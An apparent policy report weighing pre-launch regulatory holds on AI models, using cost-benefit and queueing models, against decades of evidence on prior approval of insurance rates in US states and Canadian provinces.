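A regulator deciding whether to hold one model for 30 days needs something simpler. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious defect, q the chance that review catches it, and H the harm that correction after launch could not prevent. A hold avoids that harm only if the defect exists and the reviewer catches it, so its expected benefit is p × q × H. If society loses v for each day without the model, a hold of d days costs v × d. The hold pays when:

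**p × q × H > v × d**

Suppose a 30-day hold costs $10 million a day, or $300 million in total. With a 1 percent chance of a serious defect and a 50 percent chance of catching it, the hold has a 0.5 percent chance of preventing the harm. Dividing $300 million by 0.005 shows that the hold breaks even when the harm, H, is $60 billion.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the answer moves a lot when they change.

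| Change to the example | Break-even H |
|---|---|
| None | $60 billion |
| Chance of a serious defect is 5 percent | $12 billion |
| Review catches only 10 percent of serious defects | $300 billion |
| Hold lasts 5 days | $10 billion |
| Each day is worth $1 million | $6 billion |

The value of a day should include what users and the developer lose by waiting, except for benefits that older or competing models already provide. Revenue that moves to a competitor is a loss to the developer but not necessarily to society.

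California's SB 53 counts $1 billion of property damage from a single incident as catastrophic. If H were $1 billion, the original figures would justify a hold of only half a day. A longer hold would be justified if the model were more dangerous, the review were better or waiting cost less.

H depends on how much of the harm can be prevented after launch, which depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Suppose a defect would cause $100 billion of harm if never corrected. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and could prevent 95 percent of the harm by withdrawing it, H is $5 billion. The expected benefit of review is then $25 million, which justifies a hold of up to two and a half days. If the developer publishes the weights and later correction could prevent only 10 percent of the harm, H is $90 billion and the rule justifies a hold of up to 45 days. But withdrawing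 a model helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and some harms, such as the theft of a weapon design, cannot be reversed.

Because the rule applies to the hold as a whole, a hold that is too long can still pass. Suppose H is $90 billion and extending the hold from 30 to 40 days raises the chance of catching a defect from 50 to 55 percent. The 40-day hold passes, with an expected benefit of $495 million and a cost of $400 million, but the last ten days add only $45 million in expected benefit and cost $100 million. A regulator should end the hold when another day would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

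### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a 1 percent chance of losing $60 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $600 million. A government might reasonably pay more than $600 million to avoid that risk, especially if the loss would include mass deaths, which money cannot repair. The rule also leaves out reviewers' salaries and the false alarms that can keep a safe model off the market long after the planned hold ends. If rivals face no review, a hold might lead users to switch to a less safe product.

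Review can also make developers more careful, because they know an outsider will check their tests, so it may be worthwhile even if it never catches anything. But *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) shows how fines after launch can discourage a company from looking for harm. In the paper's model, a company must divert resources from development to investigate whether its product is harmful. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, finding proof of harm only exposes the company to a fine.

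Figueroa and colleagues focus on products that companies cannot easily modify once they find a harm. AI developers can often retrain a model or add safeguards, so they have more reason to look for harms. But a rule that penalises bad test results without rewarding developers for finding and fixing problems could still lead them to run fewer tests.

Estimating q is also hard. It should count only defects that review catches because of the hold and that the developer would otherwise have released. A reviewer who repeats the developer's tests might confirm every known problem and still add almost nothing.

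### Why queues grow so quickly

A 30-day review takes longer than 30 days if the reviewer cannot start it immediately. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from filing to decision is:

**1 / (capacity − arrivals)**

Capacity is the number of filings a reviewer could complete in a year of continuous work, and arrivals are the number developers submit each year. The answer is in years and includes the wait and the review. The results below are for 20 filings a year.

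| Yearly capacity | Average review | Average wait before review | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 filings | 9 days | 9 days | 18 days |
| 25 filings | 15 days | 58 days | 73 days |
| 22 filings | 17 days | 166 days | 183 days |

An office that can handle 22 filings a year and receives 20 has little time to catch up after a busy period. One more filing a year would double the average time to a year. If developers regularly submitted 22, the queue would tend to keep growing.

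The formula assumes that one reviewer or team handles filings in order, one at a time. It also assumes that filings arrive independently and at random, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that nobody withdraws a filing. The result is a long-run average, which a new office might take years to reach. If every review took the same time, the average wait would halve, and the total time, including review, would be about 100 days at a capacity of 22. Waits could be longer if competing developers launched their models in clusters. The formula explains why a small staffing shortage can cause a long delay, but insurance filing records are a better guide to actual delays.

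Queues also raise the break-even H. If a launch worth $10 million a day were delayed the full 183 days, the delay would cost about $1.8 billion, and the break-even H would rise to $365 billion. Raising capacity from 22 to 25 filings would save about 110 days per launch, or $1.1 billion. At those values, hiring a few more reviewers would almost certainly save more than their salaries cost.

### Why a deadline can weaken review

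A legislature can set a deadline to limit the wait without hiring anyone, but the reviewers still have the same amount of work. Suppose the office with a capacity of 22 filings must cut its average time, including the wait, to 30 days. It would need to raise its capacity to about 32 by cutting the average review from 17 days to 11. Even then, the formula implies that 37 percent of filings would take longer than 30 days. To finish 95 percent on time, the office would have to average less than a week per review.

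Some of that saving might come from less paperwork. The rest would have to come from reading less, running fewer tests or asking fewer questions. If these cuts lowered the chance of catching a serious defect from 50 to 20 percent, the break-even H for a 30-day hold would rise from $60 billion to $150 billion. Researchers have looked for similar effects in drug approvals, where reviewers also face deadlines.

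If filings are approved automatically when the review deadline passes without a decision, as under an insurance deemer clause, an overloaded office will let some through unread, whereas automatic refusal leaves the bottleneck in place. A reviewer can reduce the damage by spending less time on low-risk filings and more on models whose harm would be hard to reverse, but needs enough information to tell them apart.

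A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, conclude that regulators who require authorisation should grant it leniently. A reviewer might also approve nearly every model because developers fixed the serious problems first. The approval rate is less useful than knowing whether reviewers had time to read the evidence and whether their questions changed anything.

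The legal effect of approval should depend on what the regulator has learned about risk. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* argues that fear of mistaken court decisions can deter useful activity, so companies that meet a safety standard should sometimes face lower penalties or no liability at all. This argument relies on the government gathering information about risk beforehand. Approval by silence provides no such information, so it is a poor reason to protect a developer from later action.

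### Seeing results early without a power to block

The drawback of a hold is that it delays the launch. Sharing results early need not do so if, for example, a developer has them a month before launch and would spend that month preparing anyway. The reviewer could then ask questions, warn the developer or prepare to act quickly after release. Faster action would reduce H even if the reviewer could not stop the launch.

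Suppose a reviewer without a veto catches half of serious defects, and developers act on half of the warnings. With a 1 percent chance of a defect and an H of $60 billion, early access would be worth $150 million per model on average. A 30-day hold would have an expected benefit of $300 million, but it would also cost $300 million. Early access would add only the work of filing and reviewing, plus any delay developers chose after a warning.

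A government may want the power to intervene in case a developer ignores a serious warning, and it could use that power selectively. If the reviewer held one model in 20 for 30 days, the average hold across all models would be a day and a half, at a cost of $15 million per model. If the reviewer still caught half of serious defects, the break-even H would fall from $60 billion to $3 billion. This assumes that the reviewer could identify the right models from a first reading, which is optimistic if the filing contains only the developer's conclusions.

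Early filing causes little delay only if the results already exist. If a rule requires filing 30 days before launch, a developer that finishes testing on day 80 cannot launch on day 90. It would have to postpone the launch by 20 days, to day 110, even if the reviewer had no power to block anything.

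## Comparisons across states: prices, profits and market structure

Economists have compared insurance markets in states that require prior approval of rates with those in states that don't. Most of this work covers car insurance, and it suggests that prior approval has had little effect on average prices relative to claims but has been associated with less stable prices and more drivers in the residual market. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, instead credits strong prior approval with saving drivers billions of dollars.

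### How a cross-state study works

A typical study gathers figures for every state over several years and fits an equation like this:

**loss ratio = a + b × prior approval + c × other state characteristics + error**

Prior approval equals 1 in states that require it and 0 elsewhere, so b is the estimated difference in loss ratio between a state that requires it and an otherwise identical state that doesn't. If b is 0.02, insurers under prior approval pay out two cents more in claims for each dollar of premium. Researchers can replace the loss ratio with average premiums, profits or the number of insurers.

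Premiums mostly reflect the cost of claims, so a study of premiums has to allow for differences in traffic, repair bills, medical costs and lawsuits. Loss ratios need less adjustment because they already include claims, but they can mislead when regulation raises the claims themselves. A driver who costs an insurer $700 a year in claims and pays $1,000 has a loss ratio of 70 percent. If regulation raised the claims to $770 and the premium to $1,050, the loss ratio would rise to 73 percent, and insurance would look cheaper even though the driver was paying $50 more.

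That could happen if regulators hold down premiums for risky drivers, who then have less reason to drive carefully or less often. Weiss, Tennyson and Regan (2010) looked for this effect in state data from 1980 to 1998 in *The Effects of Regulated Premium Subsidies on Insurance Costs*. Kelly, Kleffner and Li (2013) cite that paper and two others in *The Impact of Regulation on the Availability and Profitability of Auto Insurance* as evidence that stricter US regulation leads to higher claims costs and higher premiums overall.

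### Why strict states may already differ

States choose their own filing laws, often for reasons related to prices. *Rate Regulation and the Industrial Organization of Automobile Insurance* (Suponcic and Tennyson, 1998) cites research by Cummins, Phillips and Tennyson, who found that states with more accidents, costlier claims and more young drivers were more likely to regulate, and that the insurance industry's political influence also affected the choice. *The Causes and Consequences of Rate Regulation in the Auto Insurance Industry* attributes the tightening of regulation to uninsured drivers and to sharp premium increases that the public thought unfair.

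This can bias a comparison in either direction. Suppose premiums jump in one state, voters demand prior approval, and claims costs then settle down for unrelated reasons. Even if the law had no effect, the state would look expensive in a study of premium levels, and regulation would look effective in a study of premium growth since the law passed.

Researchers try to address this by controlling for known differences between states, tracking changes within states, or modelling how states choose their laws. Suponcic and Tennyson tried the last approach, but their results changed greatly with small changes to the model.

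Klein (1986), in *Regulatory Stringency and Market Performance in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, argued that earlier studies had missed the effect of regulation by grouping lenient and strict states together. Klein used data from 1973 to 1982 and counted regulation as strict if it made insurers lower their rates to reflect the income they earned from investing premiums. Stricter regulation raised loss ratios. Klein also found that insurers in less strict states could partly offset regulation of liability rates by exaggerating their costs, so a reviewer who relies on a company's own figures may approve inflated ones.

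### Average prices and profits

The estimated effect of regulation on prices has changed over time. According to Suponcic and Tennyson, studies of the late 1960s and early 1970s tended to find that regulation raised the unit price of car insurance (premiums divided by claims). Nearly every state still regulated rates then, so researchers had few unregulated markets for comparison. Regulation may also have helped insurers avoid competing on price.

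Later studies, including one by Harrington in 1987, found instead that regulation lowered the price drivers paid per dollar of claims by about 3 to 7 cents on average, and by much more in a few states. In 1989, that price averaged $1.39 in unregulated states, so the average reduction would have been 2 to 5 percent.

Harrington then repeated the exercise with about 25 years of data from across the states and summarised the results in the Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets* (2002). Prior approval was still associated with higher loss ratios, but the average difference was negligible and came mainly from the 1970s. The full analysis, a chapter in a 2002 book, adjusted for differences in coverage, expenses and the number of insurers that sell through their own agents. Kelly and colleagues quote its description of the remaining link as "economically negligible and weakly significant."

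Tennyson draws a stronger conclusion from the same literature. Citing Harrington's work and a 2001 paper by Cummins, Phillips and Tennyson, Tennyson concludes that regulation reduces both insurers' profits and the markup of premiums over claims, on average, but that its strictness varies greatly between states. Harrington and Tennyson agree on the direction of the effect, but Harrington's data cover a longer period and make a large average effect hard to believe. Another 2002 study, by Barth, found no evidence in individual companies' loss ratios that regulation reduces profitability.

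The average effect across states can be near zero even when the effects in particular states are large. Harrington describes prior approval in some states as fairly harmless, because it does not greatly delay or change market prices. A state where the regulator routinely refuses rate increases has the same law on paper.

### Volatility

Harrington found a more reliable effect on volatility. Loss ratios and the growth of drivers' spending both varied more from year to year under prior approval.

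Delay is one likely reason. If claims costs rise by 5 percent a year, an insurer that can adjust its prices freely might raise them by 5 percent each year. An insurer that has to wait until the third year would need an increase of almost 16 percent to catch up. Its customers would pay less at first, then face a sudden jump.

Tennyson had found a similar pattern in data from 1972 to 1986, according to Kelly and colleagues. Regulation made loss ratios more variable, but it did not cause the insurance industry's regular swings between high and low profits or greatly change how long they lasted.

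The Canadian evidence is mixed. In *The Effects of Rate Regulation on the Volatility of Auto Insurance Prices*, Leadbetter, Voll and Wieder examined price movements that claims costs could not explain in six provinces from 1984 to 2001, and found that regulation made premiums more volatile. Kelly and colleagues studied loss ratios instead and found no effect of prior approval on volatility. But the four Atlantic provinces all adopted prior approval between 2003 and 2005, and three of them also ordered rate cuts or freezes around the same time, which makes the effect of the approval rule hard to isolate.

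### Residual markets

The effect on availability is the most consistent finding in the US studies. Harrington found that prior approval states had larger residual markets, even after excluding the states with the largest ones. Bouzouita and Bajtelsmit found the same for 1984 to 1992 after controlling for population growth, competition, profitability and compulsory insurance laws.

For most states, though, the difference was small. Suponcic and Tennyson report that residual markets covered an average of 1.2 percent of drivers in unregulated states and 2.3 percent in ordinary regulated states between 1980 and 1990. But the five strictest states (Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey, North Carolina and South Carolina) each had at least 20 percent of drivers in the residual market throughout the 1980s.

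The Canadian results help explain the gap. Kelly and colleagues found that prior approval alone had no significant effect on the size of the residual market, whereas orders to cut rates and a cap on premiums in Alberta made it larger. This fits the idea that insurers turn drivers away because a price is too low, whether or not a regulator had to approve it first. Economic conditions affected the size of the residual market about as much as regulation did.

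Some later researchers measure how strict a state is by the size of its residual market. Their work can show what else happens in states with large residual markets, but it is not separate evidence that strict regulation creates those markets.

### Which insurers operate

Suponcic and Tennyson also asked whether regulation changes which companies sell insurance. They used annual data for all 50 states from 1987 to 1992 and controlled for the number of cars, income, population density, migration, the number of pricing territories, region and year. They classified regulation as "stringent" in the five states above because those states had large residual markets.

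Ordinary regulation made little difference to the number of car insurers. After controls, states with ordinary regulation had 3.8 fewer insurers than unregulated states (3.5 percent), while stringently regulated states had 29.6 fewer (27 percent). In the raw 1989 figures, the two regulated groups together averaged about 12 fewer insurers than unregulated states, so a study without controls could have greatly overstated the effect of prior approval in most states.

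Large, efficient insurers had the most reason to limit their business in stringently regulated states, because they could earn more by using their capital elsewhere. In 1989 the four largest car insurers had 44 percent of the market in unregulated states but only 28 percent in stringent ones. With statistical controls, the difference fell to about 4 percent of their usual share. However, their premiums grew about 8 percent a year more slowly in the stringent states than elsewhere, after allowing for growth in the whole market. Ordinary regulation had no significant effect on growth.

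If the companies that hold back have the lowest costs, a rule meant to protect customers could eventually raise average prices. Suponcic and Tennyson noted this possibility but did not measure it.

### The case for prior approval

The Consumer Federation of America's *Nationwide Study of Auto Insurance Regulation Finds that Consumers Fare Better* (2008) presents the best-known contrary evidence. From 1989 to 2005, drivers' average spending on car insurance rose by 54 percent in the 15 prior approval states, a smaller increase than under any other system except that of Massachusetts, where the state set rates. California had the smallest increase, 12.9 percent. The federation estimated that Proposition 103, the ballot measure that brought prior approval to California in 1988, had saved drivers $61.8 billion.

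The industry replied, according to Insurance Journal, that price controls drive insurers away and that most of California's savings came from lower claims costs. One trade association, NAMIC, also objected that the study compared percentage increases and ignored price levels, and said that California had the second-highest premiums in the country. But the federation's figures imply that the average California driver spent about $840 in 2005, only slightly above the national average.

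*Insurance Journal* printed the federation's figures for every state, so readers can check how much of the result depends on California. The averages below weight each state equally.

| Filing rule | Jurisdictions | Mean increase, 1989–2005 | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 15 | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Prior approval, without California | 14 | 56.9% | 57.3% |
| File and use | 23 | 68.1% | 63.9% |
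| Use and file | 8 | 70.0% | 66.2% |

Excluding California still leaves a modest gap of 11 percentage points between prior approval and file and use, or about 0.4 points a year. That gap could be due to chance, because increases varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points. The open competition group is too small to support much of a conclusion. It contained only Illinois, where spending rose by 47 percent, and Wyoming, where it rose by 101 percent.

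Another problem is that the federation sorted states by their laws at the end of the period, a criticism made in Bugg's (2011) student thesis, *The Effects of Price Filing and Other Regulation on Auto Insurance Rates*. The table counts New Hampshire and South Carolina as file-and-use states, although both were among the five strictest states in the 1980s. Correcting this would not necessarily help the industry's case, because moving both states to the prior approval group would widen the gap excluding California to about 16 points.

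Bugg compared premium levels from 1995 to 2005, controlling for income and population density, and found that drivers paid $133 more a year in prior approval states than in the least regulated ones. But as Bugg acknowledges, high prices may have led states to regulate. Bugg's thesis and the federation's study show that comparing premium levels can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing premium growth.

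California's own record shows the same difficulty. The federation's figures imply that California drivers spent about 35 percent more on auto insurance than the national average in 1989, so costs had unusual room to fall. Claims costs then fell sharply. Jaffee and Russell, whose research Litan summarises in Brookings' *Deregulating Auto Insurance* (2001), attributed most of the drop to tougher enforcement of seat belt and drunk driving laws and to the end of a type of lawsuit against insurers, and some of it to the good-driver discount that Proposition 103 required.

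Data on profits support the same conclusion. California insurers earned an average return of 10.1 percent from 1997 to 2006, compared with 8.1 percent nationally. If approval had saved drivers money mainly by reducing insurers' profit margins, their returns should have been low. The federation responds that good regulation makes insurers more efficient. This is possible, but its averages cannot separate that effect from the effects of safer roads or fewer lawsuits.

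Appel (2001) predicted what California's premiums would have been in a competitive market and concluded that drivers had overpaid by $8.6 billion to $13 billion in about a decade. That estimate appears in *Analysis of the Consumer Federation of America Report "Why Not The Best?"*, written for four insurance trade associations. The federation had instead estimated that drivers saved money, assuming that California's premiums would otherwise have grown at the national average. Neither total is strong evidence, because both depend on a guess about what would have happened without the law.

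Controlling for claims costs therefore weakens the federation's case more than removing California does. The loss ratio is the simplest such control, and Harrington's long-run comparison, which used it, showed almost no average effect.

In *Auto Insurance Regulation*, Hunter and Heller (2019) extended the federation's comparison to 2015. The average increase was 63 percent in prior approval states, 75 percent under use and file, and 79 percent under file and use. Without California, the prior approval average would be about 67 percent. Hunter and Heller concluded that other possible causes, including theft, traffic density and repair costs, did not explain the pattern, but they did not adjust the averages for these factors.

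Florida had mixed rules. NAIC listed the state under prior approval, but Hunter and Heller counted it under file and use. Their choice made file and use look worse because Florida had the third-largest increase in dollars.

Hunter and Heller suggest that scrutiny matters more than "the timing of the paperwork," since spending rose slightly less under use and file than under file and use. The figures for 1989 to 2005 show the opposite order, also with a small gap. Neither comparison gives much reason to think that filing shortly before a price takes effect produces lower prices than filing shortly afterwards. They are less informative about whether an active reviewer could make better use of the early filing.

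The federation also points to low market concentration in prior approval states as a sign of healthy competition. But Suponcic and Tennyson's results suggest that, at least in the strictest states, concentration may be lower because the largest insurers have chosen to sell less there.

Strict regulation still has supporters. In *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility*, Shearer (2026) calls on state commissioners to deny rate increases and on legislators to set minimum loss ratios. A minimum loss ratio limits the price itself, regardless of when the insurer has to file it.

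### Health insurance

The evidence for prior approval is stronger in health insurance. To compare prior approval with file and use or no rate review, researchers working with the Petris Center collected the rate review laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2001 to 2013 and checked them with state officials and legislative librarians. About 35 states had some power to block excessive health premiums just before the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health reform.

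*States with stronger health insurance rate review authority experienced lower premiums* (Karaca-Mandic, Fulton and colleagues, 2015) used these records to study people who bought their own insurance between 2010 and 2013. Premiums grew 10 percentage points less in states with prior approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports that adjusted premiums in those states fell from $3,526 to $3,452, or about 2 percent. An earlier version, *Early Evidence on Federal Rate Review Regulation and Premiums*, controlled for insurers' size, ownership and type, among other things.

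The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *State Approval Requirement Leads to Slower Increases in Health Insurance Rates* reports lower premiums in states that combined prior approval with a loss ratio requirement. Reviewers in those states had both the power to refuse a rate and a numerical standard for judging it, so the study cannot show that prior approval alone would have had the same effect.

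From September 2011, the Affordable Care Act also required a review of proposed increases of 10 percent or more. Chu and Kronick (2013), in *Health Insurance Premium Increases in the Individual Market*, found that the share of filings for increases that large fell from 75 percent in 2010 to 34 percent in 2012. This national change cannot by itself explain why premiums grew more slowly in some states than in others, though it could if states with prior approval also made better use of the federal help.

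The same federal incentives make the health study more convincing in one respect. A state that changes its law because federal money is available is less likely to be reacting to a local price spike, which is the main worry with the car insurance studies. The Petris Center's project also found that Republican states used the incentives to strengthen their review programmes.

Regulators may also have more room to lower prices in health insurance than in car insurance. The average state had 103 car insurers in 1989, while many states have had only a few significant sellers of individual health insurance. When a few sellers can charge well above cost, a regulator can cut prices and still leave them enough profit to stay, but further cuts tend to drive sellers away if competition already keeps prices near cost.

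The health result covers only four years, and Harrington's car insurance effect largely disappeared over 25 years. If health regulators were only delaying increases, the savings could shrink later.

HMP Global Learning Network describes a Kaiser report based on interviews with regulators in ten states. According to the report, states with prior approval generally found it easier to negotiate lower rates, but the insurance department's management and resources often mattered more.

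### What insurance scholars think

In early 2013, Tennyson surveyed current and former members of the American Risk and Insurance Association, an academic society. Insurance Journal reports that 161 responded. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and nearly three-quarters were university faculty.

The survey is evidence of expert opinion and adds no new data on prices. The industry-funded Insurance Research Council conducted it, and the people who chose to answer may not represent the whole field. Hunter had already complained in *Why Not the Best?* (2001) that "industry-sponsored academics" were producing reports favouring deregulation.

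Most respondents said prior approval was unnecessary for keeping rates adequate, fair and stable, or for preventing excessive profits. Most also believed drivers were no better off in states that required it. They thought regulators should try to keep car insurance affordable and available, but most opposed using premium caps or subsidies to do it.

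## States that changed their filing rules: availability and competition

Comparing a state before and after a change in its law avoids one problem with comparing different states, because the state's cities and roads stay much the same. South Carolina, New Jersey and Massachusetts loosened strict car insurance rules between 1999 and 2008, and new insurers entered all three. But none of them completely ended review before use, and each changed much more than the timing of filings. Letting insurers base prices on a driver's likely cost and turn some drivers away seems to have improved availability more than letting them change prices sooner.

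### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The simplest comparison sets a state's figures after a reform against its figures before. A better one also subtracts what happened over the same period in similar states that kept their laws:

**estimated effect = change in the reforming state − change in similar states**

If premiums fall by 8 percent in a state after a reform and by 6 percent in neighbouring states, the estimated effect of the reform is a fall of 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of national trends, such as cheaper car repairs.

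It doesn't remove the effect of timing. Legislators usually act in a crisis, and a market at its worst will often recover somewhat whatever they do. Grace (2025), in *Price Regulation and Its Effects on Insurance Markets*, a report published by an insurers' trade association, argues that price shocks tend to pass while the regulation they provoke can last for decades. If shocks do pass by themselves, some of the recovery after a deregulation would also have happened without it.

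Reforms also come in bundles, which is the bigger difficulty here.

| Reform | Filing rule before | Filing rule after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 1999 | Prior approval | Flex rating, with no approval needed for changes below 7 percent | Insurers could pass fewer customers to a shared pool, which the state then closed; they also gained more freedom in choosing customers |
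| New Jersey, 2003 | Flex rating with a narrower band | Flex rating with a 7 percent band | Insurers no longer had to accept every driver and could leave the state more easily |
| Massachusetts, 2008 | The state set the rates | Insurers file their own rates in advance, and the commissioner can disapprove them | Insurers could reject new customers and use more facts about a driver in setting prices; new entrants avoided residual market costs for two years |

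### South Carolina's shared pool

Before the reform, South Carolina's insurers had to cover high-risk drivers, but they could "cede" a policy, passing its risk to a facility that all insurers shared. The facility lost money from the start, and drivers in the ordinary market paid a fee to cover its losses. In 1988 the fee began to appear as a separate item on their bills, and Grace thinks this helped turn voters against the system.

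In *Written Statement of Proposed Testimony to the House Oversight and Reform Committee*, Murphy (2023) told North Carolina's legislators that South Carolina's residual market facility held 40 percent of the state's premiums at its peak in 1992. After the reforms, the residual market's share fell to 0.014 percent. The number of insurers more than doubled soon after the law took effect, according to Grace, and by 2004 forty new companies had almost 18 percent of the market.

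Flex rating accounts for only part of this. Murphy links the residual market's fastest fall, from 30 to 10 percent of premiums in one year, to limits on how many policies an insurer could cede. The state later replaced the facility with an assigned risk plan, which gives each insurer a share of the rejected drivers. An insurer that bears the whole loss on a bad driver has more reason to price the policy carefully or encourage safer driving than one that splits the loss with every competitor.

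In 2023, North Carolina still had prior approval and a similar facility with no limit on ceding, and the facility held 23.7 percent of premiums. Murphy blames both the approval rule and the unlimited ceding. Prior approval alone cannot explain North Carolina's figure, because Murphy counts eleven other prior approval states, and no state outside North Carolina had a residual market above 10 percent of premiums.

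The effect on South Carolina's premiums is less clear. Grace, Klein and Tennyson (2013) found in *The Effects of Regulatory Reforms in the South Carolina Auto Insurance Market* that almost every indicator of the market's health improved and that average spending on car insurance stayed below the national average. But Claims Journal's *S.C. Car Insurance Rates Outpace U.S. Despite 1999 Deregulation Law* (2004) reported that rates rose by 10.4 percent in 2002, compared with 2.5 percent in Virginia, 4.1 percent in North Carolina and 5.1 percent in Georgia. South Carolina's increase was 6.5 points above the average of those three neighbours. One year is too short to judge a reform, and a proper estimate would also subtract any difference in growth from before 1999. Murphy said that by 2023 South Carolina's premiums had grown more slowly than North Carolina's for a decade, though they were still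 higher in dollars.

Judging by loss ratios, drivers seem to have paid something for the wider choice. South Carolina's insurers paid out more in claims per dollar of premium than the national average from 1992 to 1999, and about the average after 2000. So the price of each dollar of claims probably rose relative to other states. That would make sense if the old rates were too low to attract insurers. The reform's gain in availability may therefore have depended on higher prices for some drivers.

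### New Jersey and the right to leave

New Jersey set up an association in 1983 to insure high-risk drivers and capped its rates. By 1990 the association had a $3 billion deficit. A state-run replacement lost another $1 billion in two years, and insurers, taxpayers and other drivers had to cover the losses. Insurers also had to accept all applicants. Grace reports that 25 carriers had left by 2003.

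The market recovered quickly after the 2003 law. According to Tennyson, the number of suppliers rose from 17 to 39. Grace reports that the companies that entered from 2003 to 2005 had almost 29 percent of the market by 2009, and cites state figures showing that 64 percent of policyholders had received premium reductions within two years. New Jersey still had the highest average premiums in the country in 2013, but this is weak evidence about the law's effect because the state is densely populated and has many accidents.

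The change to New Jersey's exit rules probably did more to bring in so many companies than the slightly wider flex band. An insurer that enters a state with heavy exit penalties risks being stuck there if regulators later hold prices down, so it may prefer never to enter. When New Jersey made leaving simpler, Mercury became the first new entrant in seven years and State Farm suspended its plan to withdraw. Ending the duty to accept every driver would also have made the state more attractive to insurers.

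The residual market began to shrink in the 1990s, after the state closed its second loss-making pool and about a decade before the band widened.

### Massachusetts before 2008

In 1977 Massachusetts stopped setting car insurance rates and moved to file and use, which was close to a pure change in filing rules. Premiums rose by an average of 14.5 percent, some drivers had trouble finding insurance, and the insurance division received a record number of complaints. The state ordered a rollback within the year and set rates itself again from 1978. This episode suggests that a file-and-use system can lose public support quickly, but one year is too short to tell whether insurers were overcharging or catching up after rates that had been too low.

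The state then set one schedule of rates for the whole industry and deliberately narrowed the differences in what drivers paid. Insurers could use only nine driver classes, compared with 217 in the industry's standard plan, and could not consider age or sex. Other rules limited how far rates could differ between groups and how fast any group's rate could rise. In 2004 inexperienced drivers in Boston paid an average of $1,434 for compulsory cover and received a subsidy of $520. Experienced drivers elsewhere in the state paid an average of $26 extra.

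Derrig and Tennyson (2011), in *The Impact of Rate Regulation on Claims*, asked whether these subsidies raised the cost of claims. Subsidies can weaken drivers' reasons to take care, and drivers whose premiums hardly change after a claim have less reason to avoid filing one. Using data for all 50 states from 1973 to 1998, they compared Massachusetts with other states before and after the subsidies began, controlling for traffic density, income, hospital costs, coverage limits and other factors. After 1978, claims costs per car in Massachusetts were about 29 percent higher than expected (a coefficient of 0.256 in a model of log costs, where e^0.256 ≈ 1.29).

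In the same model, ordinary rate regulation in other states had no significant association with claims costs, which points to subsidised prices rather than to review itself. However, Weiss, Tennyson and Regan did find higher costs under ordinary regulation when they accounted for the fact that states choose their own laws.

Because this result comes from one state, anything else that pushed up claims in Massachusetts after 1978 would also look like an effect of the subsidies. The state's no-fault system gave injured people a reason to inflate medical bills, and the excess costs shrank after a new fraud bureau opened in 1991. The yearly estimates show costs at about the expected level until 1981, three years after the subsidies started, so any effect built up slowly.

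Derrig and Tennyson's second test is more convincing on timing. They compared Massachusetts towns from 1993 to 2004 and found that claims costs grew faster in towns whose drivers received subsidies, and more so where the subsidies were larger. Every town was under the same filing rule, so the rule cannot explain the difference.

A simple before-and-after comparison of the residual market can be misleading. According to Grace, the residual market's share in Massachusetts fell from 73 percent in 1989 to just under 5 percent in 2006. The state still set the rates throughout that decline, which happened partly because officials pushed high-risk drivers back to ordinary insurers. Even in 2006, the share was far higher than in Illinois, where insurers could use rates before filing them and the residual market never exceeded 0.25 percent.

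### Massachusetts after 2008

In April 2008 the Massachusetts insurance commissioner began to let auto insurers set their own rates, under a system called managed competition. Insurance Journal's *Mass. Managed Auto System Brings Competition, Lower Rates, Survey Says* (2009) reported the state's own first-year results: nine new insurers, fewer uninsured drivers, fewer policies in the residual market and an 8.2 percent fall in average premiums. From 2007 to 2009 the average premium fell 12.7 percent, from about $1,057 to $923. That was the largest drop in the nation, according to Agency Checklists' *Massachusetts Auto Insurance Premiums Show Largest Drop in The Nation* (2012).

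The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Automobile Insurance* (2009) estimated that rates fell by about 7 percent in the first year after the change, but would have fallen by about 11 percent if the state had kept setting them. Rates had already dropped by 11.7 percent in the last year of state rate-setting, because claims were falling. Bodily injury losses fell by 18.2 percent between 2004 and 2007, partly because of a campaign against fraud. Between 15 and 20 percent of customers paid more after the change.

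The attorney general had represented consumers in the old rate hearings and was not neutral. The 11 percent figure also assumes that the commissioner would have kept using the same method. But the decline in claims is well documented and would have lowered premiums under either system, so the entry of new insurers is better evidence for the reform than the fall in prices.

Massachusetts still requires insurers to file rates in advance, although many accounts call the 2008 change deregulation. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Insurance Rates* requires them to file at least 45 days before using a rate. The commissioner can add up to 45 days for a hearing, pause the waiting period if the filing is materially incomplete, and disapprove the rate. Geico, Progressive and the other entrants therefore joined a market in which regulators saw every price before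 it took effect. Evidently, a wait of that length need not keep companies out if they expect regulators to allow an adequate price.

The wait did not guarantee much scrutiny either. In the last year of state rate-setting, the commissioner allowed insurers a target return of 9.64 percent. The first filings under the new system used targets as high as 15 percent, and the companies' witnesses conceded in hearings that the filings contained no calculation or data to support those targets. The commissioner accepted the figures anyway, reasoning that competition would restrain profits. For anyone designing a review of AI test results, the most useful detail in the Massachusetts Attorney General's account may be that the filings lacked supporting evidence even though they arrived on time and the commissioner had the power to refuse them.

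In a 2012 study of all three states, commissioned by the industry-funded Insurance Research Council, Tennyson reached a more favourable conclusion than the attorney general did. The council's *New Study Documents Long-Term Benefits of Rate Regulatory Reforms in Automobile Insurance* reports that spending on premiums declined "relative to previous trends or projections" and that availability held steady or improved. The industry funding isn't a reason to dismiss the findings, but a decline relative to a projection depends on the projection. The attorney general also used a projection, and concluded that Massachusetts drivers had overpaid by more than $100 million.

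### California moves the other way

California went from use and file to prior approval when voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988. If prior approval by itself drove insurers away, they would have left the state after the change.

About 25 companies a year stopped selling car insurance in California between 1989 and 1992, according to Grace. But the companies that left each year had only about half a percent of the market, and new companies roughly replaced them. Grace, a critic of the law, concludes that it did not change the structure of the market.

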